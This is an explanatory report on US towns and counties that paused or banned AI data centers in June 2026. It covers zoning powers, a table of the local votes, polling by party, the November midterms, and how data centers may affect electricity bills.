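# Local pauses and bans on AI data centers in US towns and counties, June 2026

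## The votes of June 2026 and who decides where data centers go

An AI data center is a building or campus of computers that companies use to train or run artificial intelligence models. During June 2026, town boards, city councils and county governments in Michigan, New York, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, South Carolina, Texas and Tennessee considered whether to temporarily stop new ones. Most of their votes concerned a moratorium, a temporary legal pause on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development. Several votes were only one step in a legally required series, two Kansas cities declined to pause, and Hill County, Texas, repealed its pause about three weeks after passing it.

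### What counts as a data center, and how big

Local definitions of data centers rarely single out AI. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published on the day of the city's June pause, describe a data center as any facility that holds servers and other equipment for handling digital data. Delaney (2026) reports in *Kalamazoo County’s Texas Township enacts 12-month data center moratorium* that the Michigan township's pause covers digital storage in general and gives AI and cryptocurrency mining as examples. A pause worded that way would also cover an ordinary cloud-storage building.

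A data center's size is usually measured by the electric power it draws, in megawatts (MW). A thousand MW make a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Three projects in Hood County, Texas, could together draw 3 gigawatts, enough for about 3 million homes according to the Texas Tribune (2026), or roughly a thousand homes per MW.

Data centers vary widely in power capacity. Savannah, Georgia, considered a pause starting at 10 MW, according to the City of Savannah's *Public Hearing on Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026). A project near Syracuse, New York, would have a capacity of 300 MW on 120 acres, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. The developer RCM Hill planned 1,235 MW in Hill County. Some towns use floor area instead, which is easier to check on a drawing, and developers do not always disclose power. Six of the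 seven proposals that Hood County received included no estimate of it.

### Why developers wanted rural and suburban land

Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026) classifies sites from a commercial list, current to 19 February 2026, as urban or rural using Census Bureau definitions. Pew found that 87% of operating data centers were in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones were in rural areas. About 39% of the planned data centers were in counties that had none. The planned group includes "land banked" sites, which companies hold for later use, so some of the planned rural sites may never be built.

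The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas, the vast majority of them in urban and suburban counties of more than 50,000 people. About half were on land outside any city, compared with 12% of existing data centers. This suggests that the rural sites are more often open land near a city than remote countryside.

Electricity explains much of the shift. Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, from the trade press, ranks available power above latency (the delay before data reaches a user) as the main factor in choosing a site. Bigger campuses also need more land, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that companies now go to resources such as natural gas and build the infrastructure themselves. Light regulation also attracts them. Suburbs offer large existing buildings. The Johnson County Post's *Johnson County residents wanted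 pause on data centers* (2026) describes how DAMAC Digital of Dubai wanted to convert a warehouse of nearly 400,000 square feet in Edgerton, Kansas, into an $860 million data center.

### Who controls land use

The United States has no national zoning law. States have the power to regulate land use and delegate part of that power to local governments, which use it mainly through zoning. Zoning laws set which uses are allowed where, so a factory can open in an industrial district but not on a residential street. When the city council of Adel, Georgia, passed a pause on data centers in July, it cited the state constitution for its zoning power, its home rule (authority over its own affairs) and its police power (authority to protect health and safety). The resolution is in WWALS's *Adel, GA, Datacenter Moratorium* (2026).

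Cities and towns usually zone land, but counties vary in whether they do. Sioux County Radio's *Sioux County Places One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers, Battery Storage Projects* explains that an Iowa county can zone its unincorporated area, the land outside any city or town, while cities decide for themselves within their own limits. Cities can extend those limits by annexing land. In spring 2026, the council of Salix, a small town in Woodbury County, Iowa, approved annexing about 950 acres of farmland. The utility MidAmerican Energy later confirmed its involvement in a proposed data center in the town, and Hayworth (2026) noted that no county moratorium could halt the project.

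Texas cities have zoning power, but counties typically cannot block development. "Texas has always viewed counties as rural toddlers," Robert Paterson, who teaches land-use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune.

Local governments that can pause data center construction cannot always ban it. The AI Now Institute, which advocates such limits, writes in *Bans and Moratoriums* that towns, cities and counties can prohibit data center construction. That claim is too broad for the country as a whole. The Texas counties are one exception, and in Michigan the supervisor of Garfield Township said that the township could not simply ban data centers. Milligan (2026) explained in *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers* that communities typically cannot prohibit a land use outright, especially where someone could show a court that there is a need for it.

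A state can also take power back through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or forbids a local rule. If a legislature required every county to allow data centers on industrial land, a county's pause would have no effect on that land.

### From land option to grid connection

A project usually begins privately, when a company pays for an option to buy land later on agreed terms. At the Salix site, an affiliate of MidAmerican acquired options that it plans to transfer to a future electric customer, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Potential data center sparks moratorium push in northwest Iowa* (2026). RCM Hill stated in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) against Hill County that it had spent over 16 months and nearly $1 million securing rights to more than 800 acres and the legal entitlements to build. No local body votes on these deals, and officials may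 not know what is planned. In July 2025, Hood County commissioners voted 3–1 to support "Project Patriot," which nobody at the meeting called a data center.

That vote was about money, as early votes often are. Developers ask for tax breaks, and a local government can refuse. In South Carolina the break is often a fee in lieu of taxes, a negotiated payment that replaces ordinary property tax. A county might accept a fixed yearly sum for decades, for example. Refusing the break will not stop a company that is willing to pay the full tax.

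The next step is permission to use the land for a data center. The local government's power to refuse is either strongest at this step or almost absent, depending on what its zoning code already contains.

- A by-right use is one that the government must approve if it meets the written rules, with no discretionary vote. Lawrence, Kansas, had put data centers in this class in its industrial areas, as reported in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence City Commission starts process of developing data center rules* (2026).
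- A special exception, which some places call a special or conditional use permit, is a use that needs case-by-case public review. DeKalb County, Georgia, has drafted rules that would require one for most data centers, according to WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026).
- If the zoning forbids the use, the developer must ask for a rezoning, and the council can refuse.

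A planning commission, the board that reviews such requests, often votes first. Edgerton's denied the DAMAC project in June.

Pauses can also cover permits. The City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026) lists the applications that the Georgia city's pause covers, including rezoning, land disturbance, building, special or conditional use, business licenses and certificates of occupancy. The list covers most of what a project needs from a city. For a building permit, staff mostly check plans against a code and have little room to object to the building itself, so a government that wants to delay a by-right project has to pause the permits. This can affect a company that already owns its site. DC Blox bought land beside the Nashville Zoo, and the zoo told NewsChannel 5 that the city's new pause was blocking even the permits to demolish the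 old buildings.

Data centers also need approvals from utilities and state agencies. A local water board can refuse supply, as one did to an 862-acre project in Hood County, while a state agency handles the air permit for an on-site power plant. The utility or grid operator decides whether to connect a data center to the grid, without a town vote. A utility may apply a large-load tariff, which sets special rates and contract terms for very large users and is meant to keep their costs off other customers' bills. For example, the utility might charge a data center for most of the power it reserves, even if the center uses less.

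The queue for power can make a short local delay expensive. By May 2026, large projects had asked ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, for 439 gigawatts, five times the grid's record demand, though energy experts doubt that developers will build them all. ERCOT was preparing to study large requests together in a group called Batch Zero. According to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*, RCM Hill argued that it would miss Batch Zero because of the county's pause.

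Rules can change while a project is partway along this path. A developer with vested rights may finish under the rules in force when the government approved the project or, in some states, when the developer applied. A company with a valid building permit and completed foundations would normally be safe from a later pause. Some states also have a pending ordinance doctrine, which lets a government apply a proposed ordinance to new applications before its final vote. In those states, a developer who applies the day after a county advertises a pause may have to wait. A regulatory taking is a rule that burdens property so heavily that the Constitution requires the government to pay the owner. The clearest case would be a permanent rule that left a parcel with no economic use. A six-month wait is much harder to classify as a taking.

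Changing the zoning code takes time. In Lexington, Kentucky, the planning commission has up to 60 days to send a text change to the council, which then holds a hearing or readings before it votes, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington*. Milton's attorney called the pause a planning tool that gives staff time for such a review, as recorded in the City of Milton's *Council honors Nan Buckner for lasting impact on equestrian community* (2026). York County, South Carolina, was almost three months into a nine-month pause when WSOC-TV's *York County hoping to put out bids for data center study* (2026) reported that the county still hoped to seek bids for its study.

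### The June votes

Some of the June actions were only proposals with no legal effect. On 9 June the town board of Orangetown, New York, hired a consultant to study a pause (Traster, *Town of Orangetown Hires Consultant To Study Data Center Moratorium*). The same day, Lawrence's commissioners asked staff to draft a pause within 30 days (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence City Commission interested in a moratorium on data center development*, 2026). Both places later passed a pause, but Orangetown's does not cover the DataBank expansion that residents had come to protest (WAMC, *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium*, 2026).

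A first reading is the first of several votes an ordinance must pass before it takes effect. Nashville's council voted 26–1 on first reading on 9 June (The Pamphleteer, *BL2026 1448*, 2026), but bills there need three readings, and the Nashville Scene was still reporting the second in July. Chester County, South Carolina, held its first reading on 15 June (South Carolina Public Radio, *Chester County Council approves first reading to pause future data center applications*, 2026) and its final vote five weeks later (WSOC-TV, *Chester County approves 6-month data center moratorium*, 2026). York County was at second reading in June (Hyslip, *York County Council Passes Second Reading of $1.5 Billion Biopharma Deal*, 2026).

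Once in force, a pause binds the staff who handle data center applications. The Woodbury County Board of Supervisors voted 5–0 to stop accepting, processing and approving applications for 12 months (*Minutes*, 2026). Neighboring Plymouth County's pause took effect immediately, and its supervisors can revoke or extend it at any time (KLEM, *Plymouth County supervisors approve one-year data center moratorium*, 2026). Sioux County approved a pause the same day (Siouxland Public Media, *More NW Iowa counties joining Woodbury in placing moratoriums on data centers*, 2026). Hill County unanimously repealed its moratorium on 4 June (The Lakelander, *County rescinds data center moratorium*, 2026).

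Rejecting a pause leaves the existing rules in place and does not approve any project. Edgerton's council turned down a pause within days of the planning commission's vote against DAMAC. A push for a pause in nearby Gardner also failed (Johnson County Post, *As data centers eye southern JoCo, push for Gardner moratorium fizzles*, 2026).

Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a data center ban on 2 June with 90% in favor, according to Route Fifty's *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities* (2026). None of the votes below was a ban, which would have no end date. The last column gives the end date implied by each measure's terms, but most local bodies can extend a pause or lift it early.

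| Place | June date | Body | Action | Length | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Township, Michigan | Week of 22 June | Township board | Pause passed | 12 months from 5 July | Due to end 5 July 2027, or when new zoning rules take effect | Delaney |
| Orangetown, New York | 9 June | Town board | Proposal: consultant hired | None yet | Six-month pause passed 25 August; due to end February 2027 | Traster; WAMC |
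| Milton, Georgia | 15 June | City council | Pause passed | 30 days | Extended 20 July; due to run through January 2027 | City of Milton |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | 9 June | County commission | Extension of a pause begun in July 2025 | 100 days | June extension ran to 30 September | WABE |
| Plymouth County, Iowa | 16 June | Board of supervisors | Pause passed | One year | Due to end 16 June 2027 | KLEM |
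| Sioux County, Iowa | 16 June | Board of supervisors | Pause passed | One year | Due to end June 2027 | Siouxland Public Media |
| Woodbury County, Iowa | 23 June | Board of supervisors | Pause passed | 12 months | Due to end June 2027 | Woodbury County Board of Supervisors |
| Lawrence, Kansas | 9 June | City commission | Proposal: staff to draft a pause | None yet | 24-month pause passed 14 July; due to end July 2028 | Lawrence Journal-World |
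| Edgerton, Kansas | 11 June | City council | Refusal | None | No pause came of the vote | Johnson County Post |
| Gardner, Kansas | Start of June | City council | Refusal | None | No pause came of the push | Johnson County Post |
| York County, South Carolina | June | County council | Second reading, 7–0 | Nine months | Final vote 13 July; due to end April 2027 | Hyslip; WSOC-TV |
| Chester County, South Carolina | 15 June | County council | First reading | Six months | Final vote 20 July; due to end January 2027 | South Carolina Public Radio; WSOC-TV |
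| Hill County, Texas | 4 June | Commissioners court (the county's governing board) | Repeal of the pause of 12 May | Had been one year | Pause withdrawn | The Lakelander |
| Nashville, Tennessee | 9 June | Metro Council | First reading, 26–1 | 90 days | Passed in July; 90 days would have ended in October | Nashville Scene; NewsChannel 5 |

Tom's Hardware's *Multiple small Tennessee counties pass temporary data center bans* reports that two smaller Tennessee governments, McMinnville and Coffee County, had also passed temporary bans, and that Warren and Knox counties were due to vote on 22 June.

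Local pauses were already common before June. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) counts at least 24 Georgia jurisdictions and 34 Michigan communities with a moratorium by April 2026, although News From The States put the Michigan figure at about 20 in late May. A Georgia Tech tracker listed almost 40 in Georgia by August, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Even allowing for different ways of counting, the increase suggests a faster pace over the summer.

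## Who opposed the projects and how far opposition crossed party lines

The governments that paused data centers in June 2026 ranged from heavily Republican Plymouth and Sioux counties in Iowa to heavily Democratic DeKalb County, Georgia. Campaigners and reporters often called the opposition bipartisan, and in polls, majorities of both parties opposed a data center near their homes. But Democrats objected more strongly, and Republicans who did not want a data center nearby still mostly voted for Republican candidates in November.

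### What people told pollsters

Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by telephone from 2 to 18 March whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. In total, 71% opposed it, including 48% who strongly opposed it, and 27% were in favor. The parties differed most in how strongly they opposed it, with 56% of Democrats strongly opposed compared with 39% of Republicans. When Gallup asked a similarly worded question about a local nuclear plant, only 53% were opposed. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reported no meaningful differences in opposition between urban and rural residents, or by age, race, education or income.

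Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in early summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). When Politico asked about a data center within three miles of the respondent's house, support fell from 37% in January to 24% in July, while opposition rose from 28% to 41%, according to the Electoral-vote.com article *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026). In August, Embold Research found 75% opposed in a poll for Heatmap Pro, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

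These levels vary partly because the polls asked different questions. About a third of Politico's respondents took neither side, whereas only 3% of Gallup's had no opinion. Opposition also varies with distance. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centers in the country, 52% in their state and 65% in their own town, according to Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, so some people who reject a data center nearby may still want the country to build them.

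The table gives the party breakdown in four polls. Net figures are support minus opposition, in percentage points.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | All opposed | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | 71% | 75% | 74% | 63% | Gallup |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 69% | 53% | 54% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
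| Embold Research for Heatmap Pro | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | Net −75 | Net −65 | Net −43 | TechRadar |
| CBS News exit poll | November midterms | Voters | 76% | 87% | 78% | 62% | Lundry |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 12 points in Gallup's poll, 15 in Annenberg's and 25 in the CBS exit poll. The polls sampled different groups, so this is only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

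*America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, by Teirstein and Yoder, cites a survey from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed local data centers, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. The article doesn't give the survey's date, sample size or wording. If the survey reached 150 people in each group, for example, the margin of error on the nine-point gap would be about 11 points. Both figures are also well below Gallup's 63% for all Republicans, which suggests that the Yale researchers offered different answer choices. The split may be real, but a second survey would be needed to confirm it.

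### How people voted on data centers

Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a limit on tax incentives in April by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66%, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The city now needs voters' approval to create a tax incremental district costing more than $10 million. These districts use growth in property tax revenue to repay development costs. The measure did not ban data centers. Oracle's $15 billion campus was still under construction in the city in November, according to Schulz's *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (2026).

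Monterey Park voters banned data centers in June. The official count was 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The 88% in favor was slightly below the 90% in early reports. Only another public vote can lift the ban. The neighboring cities of Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park had passed temporary pauses, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported.

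On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Supporters of restrictions won 46 and took 73% of about 260,000 votes, by Lundry's count. Schulz cites Ballotpedia's lower figure of 41 measures. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes advisory questions and counts four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, separately, which may explain some of the difference. Wilmington's council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Voters overturned all four rezonings by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

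The wording of a measure affected the result. The restricting side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers and 79% in votes on particular projects. Seven proposed pauses, all in Maine, averaged 74% support, while five general rules that did not mention data centers averaged 51%. Sprigg Township, Ohio, needed to adopt zoning to gain any say over a data center planned at an old power plant, and the measure passed with only 53%. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects, the restricting side's only defeat in Lundry's count. Officials who want lasting zoning rules may not get the votes of everyone who opposes a data center.

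*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. These places were therefore not a random sample of the country, because their residents were already organized. Ballots do not record party, but a large enough majority requires votes from both parties. In a town where 70% of voters are Republicans, an 80% vote for restrictions requires votes from at least 71% of the Republicans, even if everyone else supports the restrictions.

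Some residents instead voted against officials who had backed the projects. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed several council members in April who had backed a data center, according to Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*. In Independence, Missouri, the council approved a project by the developer Nebius 5–4, and a judge ruled in March that residents could not force a referendum on the company's tax incentives. Two of the five members in the majority lost their primaries, and in September 68% of voters chose to recall a third member.

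### Why different groups objected

In April, Gallup asked people on a web panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five raised concerns about local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher utility bills.

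Higher electricity bills were the top worry in a later survey by TrueDot.ai, which polled 1,952 registered voters nationally in late October. Lundry reports that 23% cited them, compared with 15% for harms from AI and 13% for water use. OpenAI, which needs data centers, paid for the poll. The two surveys' results may be more similar than they look, since people who complain about energy use may be thinking of their bills.

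Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs, found that Republican officials often raised tax incentives and strain on the electricity grid, while Democrats focused more on environmental effects and resource use. Both kinds of concern arose in Box Elder County, Utah, where Donald Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024. Many rural conservatives opposed a 40,000-acre data center project there, objecting to its tax breaks and its possible effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake, according to Teirstein and Yoder. Truthdig's *The Data Center Backlash Uniting America* (2026) reports that opposition in Utah brought environmentalists together with more conservative groups such as Mormon Women for Ethical Government.

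Some Black organizers see data centers as part of an older dispute over who has to live beside industry. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter told Mahoney that developers were choosing "marginalized and predominantly Black communities." Mahoney traces much of the current opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

Rural opponents often want to keep farmland in use. People on either side can appeal to property rights. A farmer may claim the right to sell to a developer, while a neighbor may argue that noise from the data center would make it harder to enjoy or sell their house.

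Distrust of technology companies also crosses party lines. In a survey that Teirstein and Yoder cite, only 7% of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions that affect their lives. People are also angry at local government. In the TrueDot poll, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves.

The national campaign has a clearer political leaning than many local campaigns. On 11 June, activists launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Truthdig reported that more than 500 organizations from 47 states had joined. Its best-known members include Food & Water Watch, Our Revolution and GreenLatinos, all environmental or progressive groups. A conservative county might pass a pause with little involvement from these groups.

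### How residents learn of a project

Companies make their early land deals in private, so residents often hear of a project only when a vote is near. Deeda Seed, a campaigner at the Center for Biological Diversity, learned of the Box Elder project on a Saturday in late April, two days before the county commissioners were due to vote. About 180 people came to protest, and the commissioners postponed the vote for a week. About 1,100 people attended the next meeting, where the commissioners approved the project. On 10 June the county passed a six-month pause, too late to affect the project.

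Residents of Wrightstown, Wisconsin, found out that village leaders had held preliminary talks with a data center developer. Schulz reports that 87% of voters there said in an August advisory referendum that they did not support data centers.

Nondisclosure agreements can delay public notice. An official or economic development agency promises not to reveal a company's name or plans, usually for a set period. The company may want to keep landowners from raising their prices or competitors from learning where it will build. Officials can then discuss water, power and tax terms with the company while residents know the project only by a code name or not at all. State law normally requires public notice and a hearing before a rezoning, and a private agreement cannot waive that duty, but officials may have spent months working on the project by the time of the hearing.

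Residents may learn of a project late even if officials signed no nondisclosure agreement. The developer may have bought the land without telling officials, or residents may have missed a legal notice in a newspaper. A resident can file a public records request for any nondisclosure agreement officials signed with the developer, its affiliates or its agents. States differ on how much of an economic development file officials may withhold.

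Early disclosure removes one grievance, though it may not win people over. Sheila Foster, a professor at the Columbia Climate School, told Construction Dive that mayors should contact affected communities early and explain both the benefits and the risks. She also recommended negotiating community benefits that residents can enforce.

### Who supported the projects

In Gallup's March survey, 34% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats favored a local data center. Two-thirds of the supporters on Gallup's April panel cited economic benefits, with 55% mentioning jobs and 13% mentioning tax revenue.

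Landowners have the most direct interest because a developer may offer a farmer far more than the land is worth for crops, and a pause can lead the buyer to look elsewhere. Some owners in Hill County, Texas, had evidently agreed to terms with RCM Hill.

Building-trades unions represent electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers, who can get years of work from a large campus. School districts often depend on property taxes, and a data center can add to the tax base without bringing in new pupils as housing would, although a tax break reduces the gain.

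Economic development officials and business groups worry that a pause or a public vote will drive away other employers too. In November, nearly 63% of voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, chose to require voter approval for any plan worth more than $450 million at a former General Motors site. The rule could apply to a factory or housing as well as a data center. The site already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce said the requirement "introduces another level of uncertainty that can cause investment to move elsewhere."

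Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, made a similar argument about Port Washington, saying that a local moratorium would discourage other advanced industries, which also depend on predictability. Ishyan Veluppillai, who tracks data center policy at the advisory firm Capstone, considered pauses and referendums imprecise and preferred negotiation. Under a community benefit plan, a developer might pay for infrastructure upgrades and contribute to libraries or schools.

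### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). It is much harder to tell how many votes the issue changed.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on how they voted for Congress, according to the Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). But roughly 90% said the same about government corruption, and 89% about the cost of living. When TrueDot asked voters to choose their most important issue, only 3% chose data centers.

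TrueDot also tested how much the question's wording changed the answer by randomly splitting its sample in half. Pollsters asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said yes. NBC's figure may therefore overstate the effect, because NBC, too, asked voters to rate the issue's importance.

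The records of defeated politicians are also hard to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had records strongly in favor of AI. This would be evidence that those records hurt them only if a smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar ones. Otherwise, the pattern could reflect a bad year for Republicans.

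*It was a data center election after all* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the issue did matter because anger about data centers fed a wider anger about prices. It concedes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, and explains that Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to draw. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

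The exit polls fit Hashim's view better. Most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, but most Republicans who opposed one still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A county official can learn more about local opinion on data centers from a referendum than from the race for Congress.

### Where the parties still divide

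The parties divide most clearly in Washington. Newsweek scored members of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, while the parties were close on the four other subjects. The Trump administration treats data center construction as a strategic priority, and Trump has publicly attacked communities that block projects. A Republican county supervisor who votes for a pause may therefore be siding with local Republican voters against the president.

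Opinion divides less clearly by party on whether states should override local governments, and Republicans disagree among themselves. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reduced local zoning power over data centers, and New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026, according to Mural. South Dakota has passed legislation that preserves significant local authority, Veluppillai told Construction Dive. Republicans controlled all three legislatures.

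Some opponents expect the issue to become more partisan. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch compared it to the early fight over fracking, telling Teirstein and Yoder that many Republicans objected to fracking at first, but it slowly became a partisan issue, and only five states now ban it. Democrats already had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026), although Climate Power, the group that publicized the result, campaigns on climate policy. However, 62% of Republican voters in the CBS exit poll in November still opposed a data center nearby, almost the same share as in Gallup's March poll.

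## Checking claims about electricity bills and water

At hearings, opponents of a data center often say it will raise electricity bills and strain the water supply, and developers often reply that it will do neither. Who is right depends partly on which grid serves the town and how the developer plans to cool the servers. Published estimates vary greatly because analysts lack companies' own data on construction and operations, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). A local official can still check many claims with a few figures from the applicant and some arithmetic.

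### How much electricity a large project uses

A data center that draws 1 megawatt (MW) for an hour uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh), or 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on a household bill.

If RCM Hill's planned 1,235 MW data center in Hill County, Texas, ran at 80% of capacity on average, it would draw 988 MW. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would use about 8.65 million MWh. The average US home uses roughly 10,500 kWh a year, according to the federal Energy Information Administration, so the data center would use as much electricity as about 820,000 homes. The equivalent number of Texas homes would be lower because they use more electricity than the national average.

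The 80% figure is an assumption, so an official should ask what average the developer expects. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses averages of 85% and 89% of peak demand, based partly on hourly readings from working data centers. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) assumes an average of 50% of capacity. The project would use as much electricity as about 520,000 homes at 50% and about 930,000 at 90%.

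Comparing a data center's electricity use to that of homes can mislead when the comparison leaves out the data center's size. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* compares one large facility to roughly 80,000 homes. That fits a data center of about 120 MW running at 80% of capacity, which is a tenth of the size of the Hill County project. The Texas Tribune's rule of a thousand homes per MW slightly overstates the number, since 1 MW running all year supplies about 830 average homes.

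### Three ways a data center can change bills

A data center can raise the wholesale price of electricity. Grid operators use the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price paid to all of them. A large new customer makes the operator turn to more expensive plants, so other buyers pay more too. Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plants to be available when demand peaks. A forecast of new data centers can raise auction prices years before anyone builds them.

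The utility may also need new lines, substations or power plants. It recovers their cost from customers under rules that regulators approve. A regulator can easily assign the cost of a short line to the one data center that uses it, but the cost of a large line that also strengthens the wider network is harder to divide.

A data center can also lower rates by sharing the cost of existing equipment. Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kWh a year and has fixed costs of $100 million a year, or 10 cents per kWh. If a data center buys another 250 million kWh and the utility needs no new equipment, the fixed cost per kWh falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $40 million a year to serve the data center, the fixed cost per kWh rises to 11.2 cents. Large customers usually pay less per kWh than households, so households would not get an equal share of any saving.

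The local electricity system determines which of these effects matters most. Texas has a competitive wholesale market but no capacity auction. The main utilities in Georgia and South Carolina own power plants and recover the costs through rates that state regulators approve. A speaker in Georgia who cites auction prices from Pennsylvania is therefore describing a different system.

### What happened to bills up to 2024

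The strongest evidence that data centers lowered bills comes from Watten and colleagues, who studied 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Companies may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, which could distort a simple comparison, so the study used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow highways. Once the analysis adjusts for population and economic output, the plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices.

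Watten and colleagues estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 12.1%. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the highway plan only weakly predicts data center growth in their main analysis. When they looked at year-to-year changes instead, they found no effect, which could mean savings take time to appear. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities help fund.

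Two county-level studies found higher electricity prices. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, compared changes across counties between 1995 and 2020, using older features such as distance from fiber routes to account for companies' choice of location. Prices rose more where data centers grew more. But when they compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect shrank by almost nine-tenths and was no longer statistically significant. This weakens the case for a local effect, although the comparison could miss increases by a utility that charges the same rates across many counties.

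Georgia Tech researchers Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found that electricity prices rose about 5% after a data center entered an area, in places where they could measure the effect cleanly. That would add $7.50 to a $150 monthly bill. Alvarez and colleagues caution that companies choose counties with good infrastructure and expected growth, so some changes after a data center opens might have happened anyway.

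Developers may also cite a review that the industry's Data Center Coalition paid for. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The reviewers work for the consulting firm E3, which also produced some of the studies. In one, for Virginia's legislative audit commission, E3 found no shift of costs to households in the largest data center market. In another, it found that Amazon data centers each brought in an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve.

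Even a data center that gets no subsidy and pays its full share of a utility's costs could raise bills by pushing up the wholesale price of electricity that everyone pays.

### What has changed since

Data centers use about 4.5% of US electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects their share to reach 9.5% to 15% by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Past savings may not continue if the power supply can't keep up. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

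This may already be happening in the region run by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Wholesale power there cost $116.53 per MWh in the first seven months of 2026, up 46% from a year earlier, according to Utility Dive (2026). PJM's independent market monitor attributed $10.48 of that to existing and expected data centers, or about one cent per kWh. The monitor counted only capacity costs, so its estimate excludes any effect on energy prices or transmission.

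Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed 38% of the cost of the July 2026 capacity auction to data centers, and 46% of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. Even Beer and colleagues, whose review was industry-funded, attributed about half of an earlier jump in capacity prices to growing demand, mainly from data centers, and the other half to factors such as new market rules and plant retirements.

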